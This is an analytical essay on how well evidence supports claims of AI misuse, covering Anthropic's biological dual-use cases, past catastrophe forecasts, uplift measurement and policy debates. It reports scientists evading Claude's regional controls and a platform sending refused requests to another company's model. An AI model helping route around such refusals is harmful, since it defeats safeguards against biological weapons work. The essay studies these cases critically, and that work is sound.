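Claude largely complied with requests from the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin projects, although some news headlines, such as WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, could suggest that filters stopped all this work. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were not novices and did not ask how to make one. Anthropic later banned accounts. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the platform the scientists used regained access within days and arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

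Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and many details of the organisms and techniques. It explained that the people were working scientists, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Naming them could put them in danger, and publishing the techniques might help someone else. But without this information, outside experts can't judge whether the research was suspicious.

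Anthropic explicitly estimated uplift only for the bird flu project, where it judged Claude's help to be limited. It said that Claude's help across the dual-use cases it had seen ranged from organising documents to real research assistance. The orthopoxvirus application is the clearest example of saved time, since a draft with a hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan would normally take a scientist much longer than an hour. However, the project aimed to weaken the virus, and writing a proposal is a small part of carrying out an experiment. Anthropic did not report whether the proposal won funding or whether its science was good.

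All five cases involved scientists, so they provide almost no evidence about Amodei's fear that AI will give a violent loner a virologist's ability. They are more relevant to the concern that AI will speed up experts' work. Anthropic considered them evidence that institutions linked to "state actors of concern" were evading its controls to use AI in dual-use research. It did not claim that they showed an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

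### Whether the cases show a weapons programme

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected that the evidence could not establish any connection with a state weapons programme. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes his argument that the pathogens already cause disease in various parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement is not suspicious either, because armies also study diseases that threaten their own troops. His argument about natural pathogens fits the virus research better than the venom project, but venoms also have well-known medical uses.

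Evading Anthropic's controls does little to distinguish vaccine research from weapons development in a country where Claude is unavailable, because everyone who uses it there has to get round the block. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but ambitious scientists may simply want the best available tools. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers evading a geographic block. The request to keep the toxins' identities vague is more unusual, although a laboratory might also do this to protect unpublished work.

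Anthropic also argues that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated user, because capable attackers hide their purpose behind plausible research. It adds that scientists working on a weapons programme may not know its purpose themselves. In the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, thousands of researchers worked on biological weapons, and most believed that they were doing basic or defensive research. This history is a good reason not to treat an innocent explanation as proof of innocence. But Anthropic's argument is difficult to test. If Anthropic would expect innocent-looking conversations from both a hidden weapons programme and ordinary science, those conversations cannot be evidence for either.

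Koblentz said he would look at the researchers' publications and interests, their institution's affiliations, their funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A laboratory that publishes its results, works with foreign hospitals and receives money from a health ministry would look much less suspicious than one that had stopped publishing and answered to a weapons directorate. Anthropic withheld most of the information outsiders would need for these checks, but it shared its findings in the chikungunya case with government authorities, who may be able to combine them with intelligence about the institute.

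Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This is useful because it sets the alarming cases against more typical ones. But as Gounder notes, the company did not say how many efforts had that potential. Three would be under 10 per cent of the total and 15 would be over 40 per cent, and in either case most of the efforts would still be ordinary civilian science.

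### Seeing only some of the cases

AI companies learn about misuse mainly from their own services. Anthropic cannot see what someone does with a model downloaded to a private computer, and the NCSC says that attackers are using "cheap, capable open models". A fall in misuse of Claude could mean that attackers have given up or that they have moved elsewhere. In the chikungunya case, the platform sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse, while its users kept returning to Claude for other work. Anthropic did not say whether the other model answered those requests.

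The cases a company detects may also differ from those it misses. Careless attackers leave more evidence, so published cases may make attackers look less competent than they are. Anthropic then chooses which detected cases to publish, and says the cases in its September collection "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel examples. Its study of banned accounts was also selective, since it included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

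Selection of this kind can make coincidences look like a pattern. Suppose scientists use a model for 50,000 legitimate biology projects, and one in 10,000 looks as alarming as the published cases. An investigator would find five alarming projects even if nobody had harmful intentions. Five cases therefore mean little unless we know how many projects the company chose them from. The 30-day search is a better starting point because Anthropic defined a period and a group of institutions before describing what it found.

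Anthropic has motives both to publish reports of sophisticated misuse and to withhold them. The reports advertise the power of its models and support its argument for restrictions, but they also expose failures in its safeguards. Publication is voluntary, which Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, emphasised as a weakness while crediting the company for publishing. If companies stop publishing, the number of known cases could fall while misuse continues.

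### An incident report that could support an uplift claim

An incident report could supply much of the missing evidence if investigators had both the attacker's conversations with the model and the victim's records. The victim could confirm what the attacker damaged or stole. The conversation logs could show whether the model, people or ordinary software carried out each step, and how often the model failed. Investigators could publish enough technical evidence for other victims to recognise the attack, and let an independent body check whatever is too sensitive to release.

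The report would also need to compare what the attackers did with AI to what they would have done without it, and the result can depend on the measure used. According to CrowdStrike, the group planted malicious software at nine of about 200 targets. Suppose that without AI it would have had time to attack only 20 and would have succeeded at two. AI would then have raised the number of victims from two to nine but cut the success rate from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent, so someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that AI had made the group less dangerous.

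Investigators can compare a group's activity before and after it started using AI. Other things change over time, so they should also follow groups that have not yet adopted it. If groups using AI went from four victims a month to ten, while similar groups without it went from four to seven, about three of the six extra victims would be due to AI. This assumes that the two sets of groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which may be wrong if the most ambitious criminals adopt AI first. Investigators could check the estimate by rebuilding a victim's network and asking testers of similar skill to repeat the attack, some with the model and some with ordinary automated tools.

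To avoid choosing only dramatic examples, researchers would decide in advance which cases to include, such as every intrusion that a national agency investigated in a given quarter. They would also count failed attacks and attacks that didn't use AI. For attacks on infrastructure, they would record separately whether the intruder reached office computers, reached control equipment, or interrupted a service.

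In a biological case, specialists could compare the researchers' plans from before and after Claude's involvement without knowing which was which, then check whether the laboratory used the model's suggestions and whether the experiments worked. If the revised plans were no better, or the laboratory had been progressing just as fast before it used Claude, the case would count against the uplift claim. If the suggestions solved a problem that had held up the work for months, and similar scientists with the same literature and software could not solve it, the case would be strong evidence of uplift. Showing that the work was meant for a weapon would still require the facts on Koblentz's list.

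## Past warnings and what followed

People were warning of catastrophic attacks long before chatbots existed, and enough time has passed to compare some of those warnings with events.

| Warning | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US commission, 2008: terrorists will probably use a weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | Hoaxes and a few failed attempts with ricin |
| Martin Rees, 2002: a biological attack or accident will cause a million casualties | End of 2020 | COVID-19, whose origin is still in dispute |
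| Leon Panetta, 2012: a "cyber Pearl Harbor" | None | Short power cuts in Ukraine, then about $10 billion of damage from NotPetya |
| OpenAI, 2019: people could misuse the GPT-2 language model | None | No strong evidence of misuse nine months later |
| Security experts, October 2026: attackers could take over PHP websites en masse | None | Some targeted break-ins, but no reports of mass exploitation by 26 October |

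### The 2008 commission

Congress asked the nine-member WMD Commission to study weapons of mass destruction. In its 2008 report, *World at Risk*, the commission predicted that, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commissioners thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

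Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, noted that the deadline had passed without an attack of this kind. But the forecast gave no minimum number of deaths, so people could disagree about what would have fulfilled it. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, said the forecast relied on a government estimate in which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". The commission's chairman, Bob Graham, pointed out that the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed only five people but cost billions of dollars. American law defines "weapon of mass destruction" even more loosely. Prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one after two home-made bombs killed three people in April 2013. By that definition the forecast came true, although the commission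 had written about biological and nuclear weapons.

Because its warning included the word "unless", the commission could also defend it by saying that the world had acted. Mauroni doubted that government policy deserved the credit. He thought the campaign against al Qaeda might have disrupted terrorists' plans, or terrorists might never have been very interested or capable. He also argued that the United States still had no viable programme against bioterrorism, which makes it hard to claim that the world had acted.

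Five years without an attack are also weak evidence against a forecast of "more likely than not". If the commission meant 50 per cent and a sceptic had said 10 per cent, those five years favour the sceptic by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.5). A longer period is more informative. A 50 per cent chance over five years is about 13 per cent a year, and at that rate the chance of no attack in the 18 years from the end of 2008 to the end of 2026 would be about 8 per cent. Terrorists have not carried out a mass killing with a biological or nuclear weapon in that time, so the commission's estimate was probably too high for an attack on that scale.

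The body of the report was more cautious than its summary. It accepted the view of officials and outside experts that no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, though a group might quickly gain that ability by recruiting specialists. Some press coverage went further than the summary. *Censored scenes from the Congress WMD report* (The Register, 2008) quotes a Houston newspaper that told readers the United States could expect an attack, although the commission had said "somewhere in the world". The Register also found that the commission had not consulted Milton Leitenberg, a well-known critic of bioterrorism warnings, although its staff had his writings. In January 2010 the WMD Commission (2010) repeated the forecast with the same deadline.

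### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, a British astronomer, predicted on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, bet $400 against him in 2017.

Rees and Pinker's arguments about biological disaster resemble today's dispute about AI. In *Wuhan wager*, Ridley quotes Rees's expectation that by 2020 "thousands – even millions – of people" would be able to cause such a disaster. Rees worried about "individual weirdos" as well as organised terrorists. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. He also thought pessimists get an unfair advantage in such debates because people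 regard them as serious and responsible.

COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people. Pinker had won the bet if the virus came from an animal, and Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The two men wrote in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), that most experts favoured an animal origin when the bet fell due. Rees and Pinker still agreed to wait, because they could not rule out a laboratory leak.

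In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule for settling their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Shortly before the deadline, Ridley found that none had. Most had expressed no view, which counted in Pinker's favour, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker was therefore about to win, although he now put the chance of a leak at 60 per cent and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards one. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and agreed that winning it would not resolve the scientific question.

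A poll settled another bet about COVID-19. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reports that the blog's author won $250,000 in 2026 by betting that superforecasters would not come to favour the laboratory-leak explanation within two years. The poll gave a clear result, but it measured opinion rather than the origin of the virus. The winner admitted he had been betting at least as much on how rarely decisive evidence turns up so long after an event.

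The bet covered both accidents among professional scientists and deliberate attacks, which are different dangers. Even proof of a leak would therefore have been little evidence about the threat from Rees's "weirdos".

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. He described attackers derailing trains, contaminating water supplies and shutting down power across large parts of the country. He did not say when this might happen.

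Hackers have since cut off electricity, but not for long. In December 2015 they took control of equipment at three Ukrainian distribution companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Staff restored it within roughly six hours, partly by operating switches by hand. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

NotPetya did much more damage. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid this destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

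That is ten times the monetary threshold in xAI's framework, though much of the loss came from interrupted business rather than damaged property. Events could be said to have proved Panetta right if catastrophe is judged by cost, but not if his words are taken literally, since nobody derailed a train or poisoned a city's water, and NotPetya caused no confirmed deaths. Ukraine and the United States blamed Russia for these attacks, so the attacks are also weak evidence that ordinary criminals could do the same.

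### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing English. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. It released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

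When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it described the decision as an experiment and did not predict mass deaths or any other catastrophe. Critics remember OpenAI calling a harmless model too dangerous to release, which is a stronger claim than its original statement made.

The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, so people could get one almost three months before OpenAI's release. No obvious wave of misuse followed. The concern looks more accurate as a forecast about later models. In 2024 OpenAI reported that propaganda groups linked to Russia, China and Iran had used its newer models to write articles and comments, though without reaching large audiences.

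### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but believed nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed in place. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, built a working attack, later named PHP2Shell.

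The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released emergency patches on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts came on 17 October and that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. Public services, banks and Europe's largest port took systems offline. Reinboth (2026), in the German explainer *Die KI-Hackingwelle, verständlich erklärt*, stresses that they did this because they feared a hack, not because of an actual one.

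Attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws greatly outnumbered known successes. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of widespread exploitation. A researcher had recorded 35 takeovers of decoy servers, but he had set them up to be easy targets. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

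A serious case emerged on 28 October, when Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government. Journalists still described the episode in opposite ways. Whittaker wrote that the world had "largely averted" a wave of mass hacks, while Ferreira (2026), in the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as ravaging servers.

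In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked on 3 December whether this had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". If the patches and shutdowns had prevented a disaster, sites that did nothing should have suffered much more than sites that acted. In the blog post *Weekly Update 527*, security researcher Hunt (2026) points out that huge numbers of neglected sites remained open to attack, yet the predicted disaster did not happen. Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, had also found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Both observations suggest the warning overstated how easily attackers could use the flaws.

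But Hunt was writing only six days after the patches, and the owner of an abandoned site may not notice a break-in. SC Media UK also reported that the security company Trail of Bits had built an exploit and not released it. The company's head said the exploit worked against ordinary server settings. If so, the flaws were as dangerous in skilled hands as people feared, and the calm was partly because the team kept its work private. The warning was right that servers were vulnerable, but wrong if it meant mass break-ins within days.

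Researchers could test how much the patches helped by randomly sampling servers that were vulnerable on 21 October. If attackers had broken into 2 per cent of those that stayed unpatched and 0.1 per cent of those patched within a day, patching would deserve much of the credit, provided the two groups were otherwise similar. If the rate was 0.1 per cent in both groups, patching would deserve little of it.

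### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Biological warnings rest on far fewer real cases than cyber warnings do. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. The WMD Commission described four cases.

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
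| Rajneeshee cult, Oregon, 1984 | Contaminated salad bars to keep voters at home | 751 people ill |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo, 1990s | Released anthrax bacteria from a roof, but of a harmless strain | No known casualties |
| Al Qaeda, 1999–2001 | Hired two people in turn to develop an anthrax weapon | No known weapon |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators | 22 infected, of whom 5 died |

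Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence that skill is the main barrier. The cult had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill, yet it used a strain of anthrax that vets use in vaccines. Transformer reports that the cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands, if it had spread the nerve agent as it first planned. Sarin is a chemical, so the attack isn't evidence about how hard it is to grow a pathogen, but it shows that attackers can make a weapon and still fail to use it effectively.

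The anthrax letters also fit this explanation. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for decades in the army's biodefence laboratory. If that is right, one expert succeeded where a wealthy cult had failed. But Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The same letters can support an explanation based on motive, which is that people with the skill to cause a catastrophe rarely want one. Someone able to prepare dangerous spores chose to post them in envelopes, which is a poor way to kill as many people as possible. Similarly, the Rajneeshees wanted to win a local election and had no need to kill anyone.

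Al Qaeda's failure appears to have been organisational. Its first recruit, a Pakistani vet, left because he was unhappy with his pay. The second, who had studied biology in California, fled when the United States invaded Afghanistan. The group had the motive and could find people with some training, but it could not keep a project going.

How much AI adds to the danger depends on which of these explanations is right. If skill is the barrier, a model that can recognise that a strain is harmless or that a plan for releasing an agent is poor could be very dangerous. If organisation is the barrier, a model might help by letting one person do the work of several. If motive is the barrier, better advice changes little. Skill, motive and organisation can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and four cases can cover at most half of them. The cases also differ in agent, country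 and decade, so nobody can isolate the effect of one factor.

The commission concluded that the United States should worry more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists acquiring the skills of biologists. Amodei fears that AI will make it easier for terrorists to acquire those skills. The past cases cannot show whether he is right, because none of the attackers had AI to help them.

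### What the record can show about AI

The record gives some reason to distrust predictions of imminent catastrophe. Apart from Rees's bet, whose outcome is disputed, there were four warnings, and none was followed by the worst outcome people feared within the period examined here. But the sample is small, and even if such warnings came true half the time, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of all four being wrong. These are also famous warnings rather than a random sample, and OpenAI's was much milder than the others.

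Claims about capability proved more accurate than claims about attacks. Hackers proved able to cut off power, and PHP servers were vulnerable. Rees expected thousands of people to be able to cause a biological disaster, and Righetti's later estimate that 89,000 people could carry out an attack is consistent with that. People were wrong, or at least too early, about how soon someone would use such abilities to do enormous harm.

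Defenders of the new warnings can answer that a quiet past is weak evidence about a new capability. If models first become able in 2027 to guide a novice through an attack, someone who expects attacks to follow and someone who does not would both have predicted a quiet 2013, so that year is not evidence for either view. The PHP bugs are a small example. They seemed harmless in 2024, and two uneventful years would have supported that judgement, until a team using AI proved it wrong.

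This argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats the old record as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to expect an attack soon, because the earlier forecasters also thought that technology was about to change everything. In 2008 the commission wrote that scientists would soon be able to synthesise nearly any virus whose genetic sequence was known. The technology did advance, but no known mass-casualty attack followed. The record is therefore most useful for judging what a new tool may leave unchanged, especially how many people want to cause a catastrophe, and least useful for estimating what those people could do with the tool.

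### Rules for a bet or forecast

A forecast can specify a date, a size and a type of attacker and still not have a clear result. The commission's experience suggests that a forecast should describe the smallest event that would count, so that nobody can later count a letter bomb when the forecast meant a massacre. The measure of harm also matters. Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes a version of the prediction from Rees's book in which the event will have "killed a million people". The Long Bets version says "casualties", which can include people who fall ill and recover.

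Forecasters of AI misuse should exclude accidents and specify what would prove that AI played a part. For example, they could require an official inquiry to find, from the attacker's conversations and laboratory records, that a model had solved a problem the attacker had failed to solve without it.

Any condition in a forecast needs its own test. A forecaster could replace "unless the world acts" with two probabilities, one if Congress makes DNA suppliers screen their orders by a certain date and another if it does not. Only the forecast whose condition came true would receive a score.

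A bet's terms should require the judge to answer and should name a replacement in case the judge's institution closes. If the evidence is too poor for a decision, both sides should get their money back. Under that rule, Rees and Pinker could have called off their bet instead of settling it because health agencies had said nothing.

Two people who disagree about a probability can both expect to gain from a bet only if its odds fall between their estimates. Gwern writes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that Long Bets requires even odds. At even odds, someone who puts the risk of an attack next year at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.15 per cent would both bet against an attack, so they could not bet with each other. They could if the more worried person staked $1 against the other's $199. By their own estimates, the worried person would gain about $1.00 on average and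 the sceptic about $0.70.

The sceptic would almost certainly win that bet in any one year, so the two should also bet on an earlier step, such as whether novices succeed in the next laboratory trial.

A forecast that followed these rules might give a 2 per cent chance that, by the end of 2029, someone not working for a state will deliberately release a pathogen that kills at least 100 people, having relied on an AI model to make or release it. Three named investigators would have until the end of 2031 to decide whether the forecast had come true. They would publish their reasons, and the forecast would count as unresolved unless at least two of them agreed on an answer.

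## How the claims are used in public argument

People have cited the danger of AI misuse to support laws, call for better defences, argue against Chinese models and show how powerful a new product is. A claim with enough evidence for one of these uses may have too little for another.

### Laws and defences

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Gupta and Reddie point out in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that the order cited dangers such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, but used computing power to decide which models it covered. Anyone with a developer's records could check whether a model exceeded the threshold, but no test of the model could show that the threshold was too high or too low, because the order did not tie it to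 a measured ability.

In early 2024 the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* that nobody knew enough about what makes a biological model dangerous to say where a threshold belonged. His example was an mRNA-design model trained with about $1,000 of rented computing. He thought governments should instead control the physical steps, for example by requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

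On 4 June 2026 Ball joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to check orders and customers and to keep records. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise their open letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories mention that AI now outperforms virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but they call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They also say that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

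Screening DNA orders would make sense even if chatbots gave novices no help, because a trained attacker can also order DNA. The signatories cite AI mainly to explain why Congress should act quickly. This probably helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, could sign alongside Amodei.

The law would put the cost on DNA suppliers rather than AI companies. Several heads of DNA companies also signed, although companies that already screen orders would benefit from a rule that made cheaper rivals do the same. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists free screening tools that small suppliers can use, in response to the worry that such a law would favour large ones.

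Others use the claims to call for stronger defences. After scientists used AI to produce new viruses, Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for a layered system of defence before AI-enabled weapons become "demonstrably effective". The same argument can support requests for biosecurity funding to build such a system. But the viruses are weak evidence about what novices could do with AI. According to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, a Stanford team reported in August that it had designed one using a different kind of AI from the models behind chatbots. That is a claim about what specialists can do with specialised software. The case for faster outbreak response is stronger if it also rests on natural epidemics, which happen whether or not anyone misuses AI.

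### The case against Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They wrote that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which they described as "deemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier". They added that users could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing.

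The chairs concluded from this that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind American ones in cyber security. The comparison barely supports that conclusion. Five months is close to six, and it is within the four-to-seven-month gap AISI had already found between downloadable and closed models. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger American model than Mythos Preview, also came out in September.

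The comparison came from an American AI developer, which the chairs did not name in their summary, and American developers compete with Zhipu. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, partly supported the comparison when it found that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That ranking compares the model with other downloadable models, not with Mythos Preview.

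The proposed remedies are also poorly suited to the cyber danger. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models. A criminal can still download Zhipu's model after federal contractors stop using it. An equally capable American open-weight model would give the criminal another option, because users can remove its safeguards too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that also warns about Chinese AI, accepts that some of the dangers come with any capable system that lacks adequate safeguards.

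The remedies make more sense as a response to dependence on China. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model. This estimate is a reason to want American alternatives, but it is little evidence of whether hackers can shut down a power station.

Anthropic has also used the danger of misuse against Chinese rivals. In its September 2026 report on misuse, it accused Chinese laboratories of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose by Alibaba between May and July. It said its own research showed that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the answers contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. This claim is testable and,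 if true, important. Because it also supports action against companies that sell cheaper competitors to Claude, an outside laboratory should repeat the experiment.

### Danger as a sign of power

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is very good. The House chairs used Mythos Preview's restricted release as a measure of another model's power, although such a restriction reflects the company's caution as well as the model's ability.

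On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. The announcement was both a warning and an advertisement. Experts who can examine the attack can assess it without deciding which purpose Anthropic had in mind.

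### How one report changed in the retelling

In the biology section of the same September report, Anthropic wrote that scientists had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and added that the five cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats".

The next day Bettelheim and Owens of Axios called the cases "potential instances" and quoted the sentence about imminence. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* was also careful, describing research that "could potentially aid" weapons development. But its headline also mentioned "Iran-linked cases", which involved influence campaigns, surveillance and US naval forces. Anthropic had withheld the names of the countries in the biological cases, so a reader could easily link those cases to Iran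 without any evidence.

Other outlets presented a possible use of the research as its purpose. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* began by reporting that scientists "were using its AI models to create potential biological weapons", and quoted Anthropic's statement that it did not assert intent only in the last paragraph. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* omitted the word "potential" and reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". If true, this would be evidence of several weapons programmes, which Anthropic did not claim to have found.

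Anthropic's presentation made these mistakes easier to make. It put the cases under the heading of biological misuse, in a report that also covered spies and extortionists. The title of the bird flu case describes a programme "engineering" a highly pathogenic virus, while the text says that all the evidence pointed to a plan in its very early phases. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, a more ordinary reason that a headline about scientists caught developing weapons leaves out.

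The June letter to Congress was also restated in stronger terms. The signatories wrote of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barrier holding attackers back would erode. The headlines *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026) and The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* both went further than the letter. Wormuth, who signed it as head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, described the risk as present rather than possible when she wrote that AI and DNA synthesis together "can meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse".

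### The charge of self-interest

Amodei's plan of 30 November would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", whereas companies with small custom models cannot. The plan responds largely to the fear that AI could escape human control, but people raise the same objection to laws against misuse.

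Regulation could plausibly burden small developers more than large ones. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, and half the revenue of a company earning $10 million. A law could exempt small developers, but people can also misuse small models, especially those they can download and modify. A wider exemption would protect competition better but leave more of the misuse risk outside the law.

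Sacks had been making the charge since September. He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he suggested researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Coxon had publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. If even an attack on Anthropic counts as part of its campaign, it is hard to see what would count against Sacks's theory. He could make it testable by saying what evidence he would expect to find, such as messages in which Coxon planned the resignation with the company.

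Someone can accept the charge of regulatory capture and still believe the danger is real. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks prefers to rely on product liability to discipline the companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Both are suspicious of the companies' motives but reach opposite conclusions about government approval of models, so suspicion alone does not determine which policy to support.

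### What a motive does to the evidence

A company's motive affects how strongly its claim counts as evidence, but does not make the claim false. Suppose a company would warn of a danger with 90 per cent probability whether or not the danger were real, because warnings help its business either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so the warning is not evidence for or against the danger. AISI's tests of the Astra models would be just as informative even if OpenAI's executives were entirely cynical.

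A warning that goes against a company's interests deserves more weight, because the company would be less likely to give it without believing it. If a company would issue such a warning 60 per cent of the time when it believed in the danger and 20 per cent of the time when it did not, the warning triples the odds that the company believes in the danger.

Anthropic has taken some losses. In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, though Amodei was still asking for a law. In June, the US Commerce Department had put export controls on Anthropic's newest products because of their hacking ability, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026)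 reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, so speaking out may also have lost them political goodwill.

These costs are limited evidence. The government had lifted the export controls by early July, and a company might accept six weeks of controls to gain a reputation for responsibility. Even a very expensive warning shows mainly that the company believes what it says, and the tests are still needed to judge whether that belief is correct.

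People who want fewer restrictions also have financial interests. Nvidia would lose chip sales if governments tightened export limits, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year over China and open models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use, so they might have to pay for replacements if those models were banned.

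Gupta and Reddie describe how governments can loosen controls without answering the original security claim. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework to limit the spread of advanced chips and models. Within four months it said it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. According to Gupta and Reddie, the department did not address the misuse the framework was meant to prevent. In December 2025 the administration allowed exports of powerful Nvidia chips to approved customers in China under a revenue-sharing arrangement. Economic interests can therefore distort the case for relaxing controls as well as for imposing them.

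### Secret evidence

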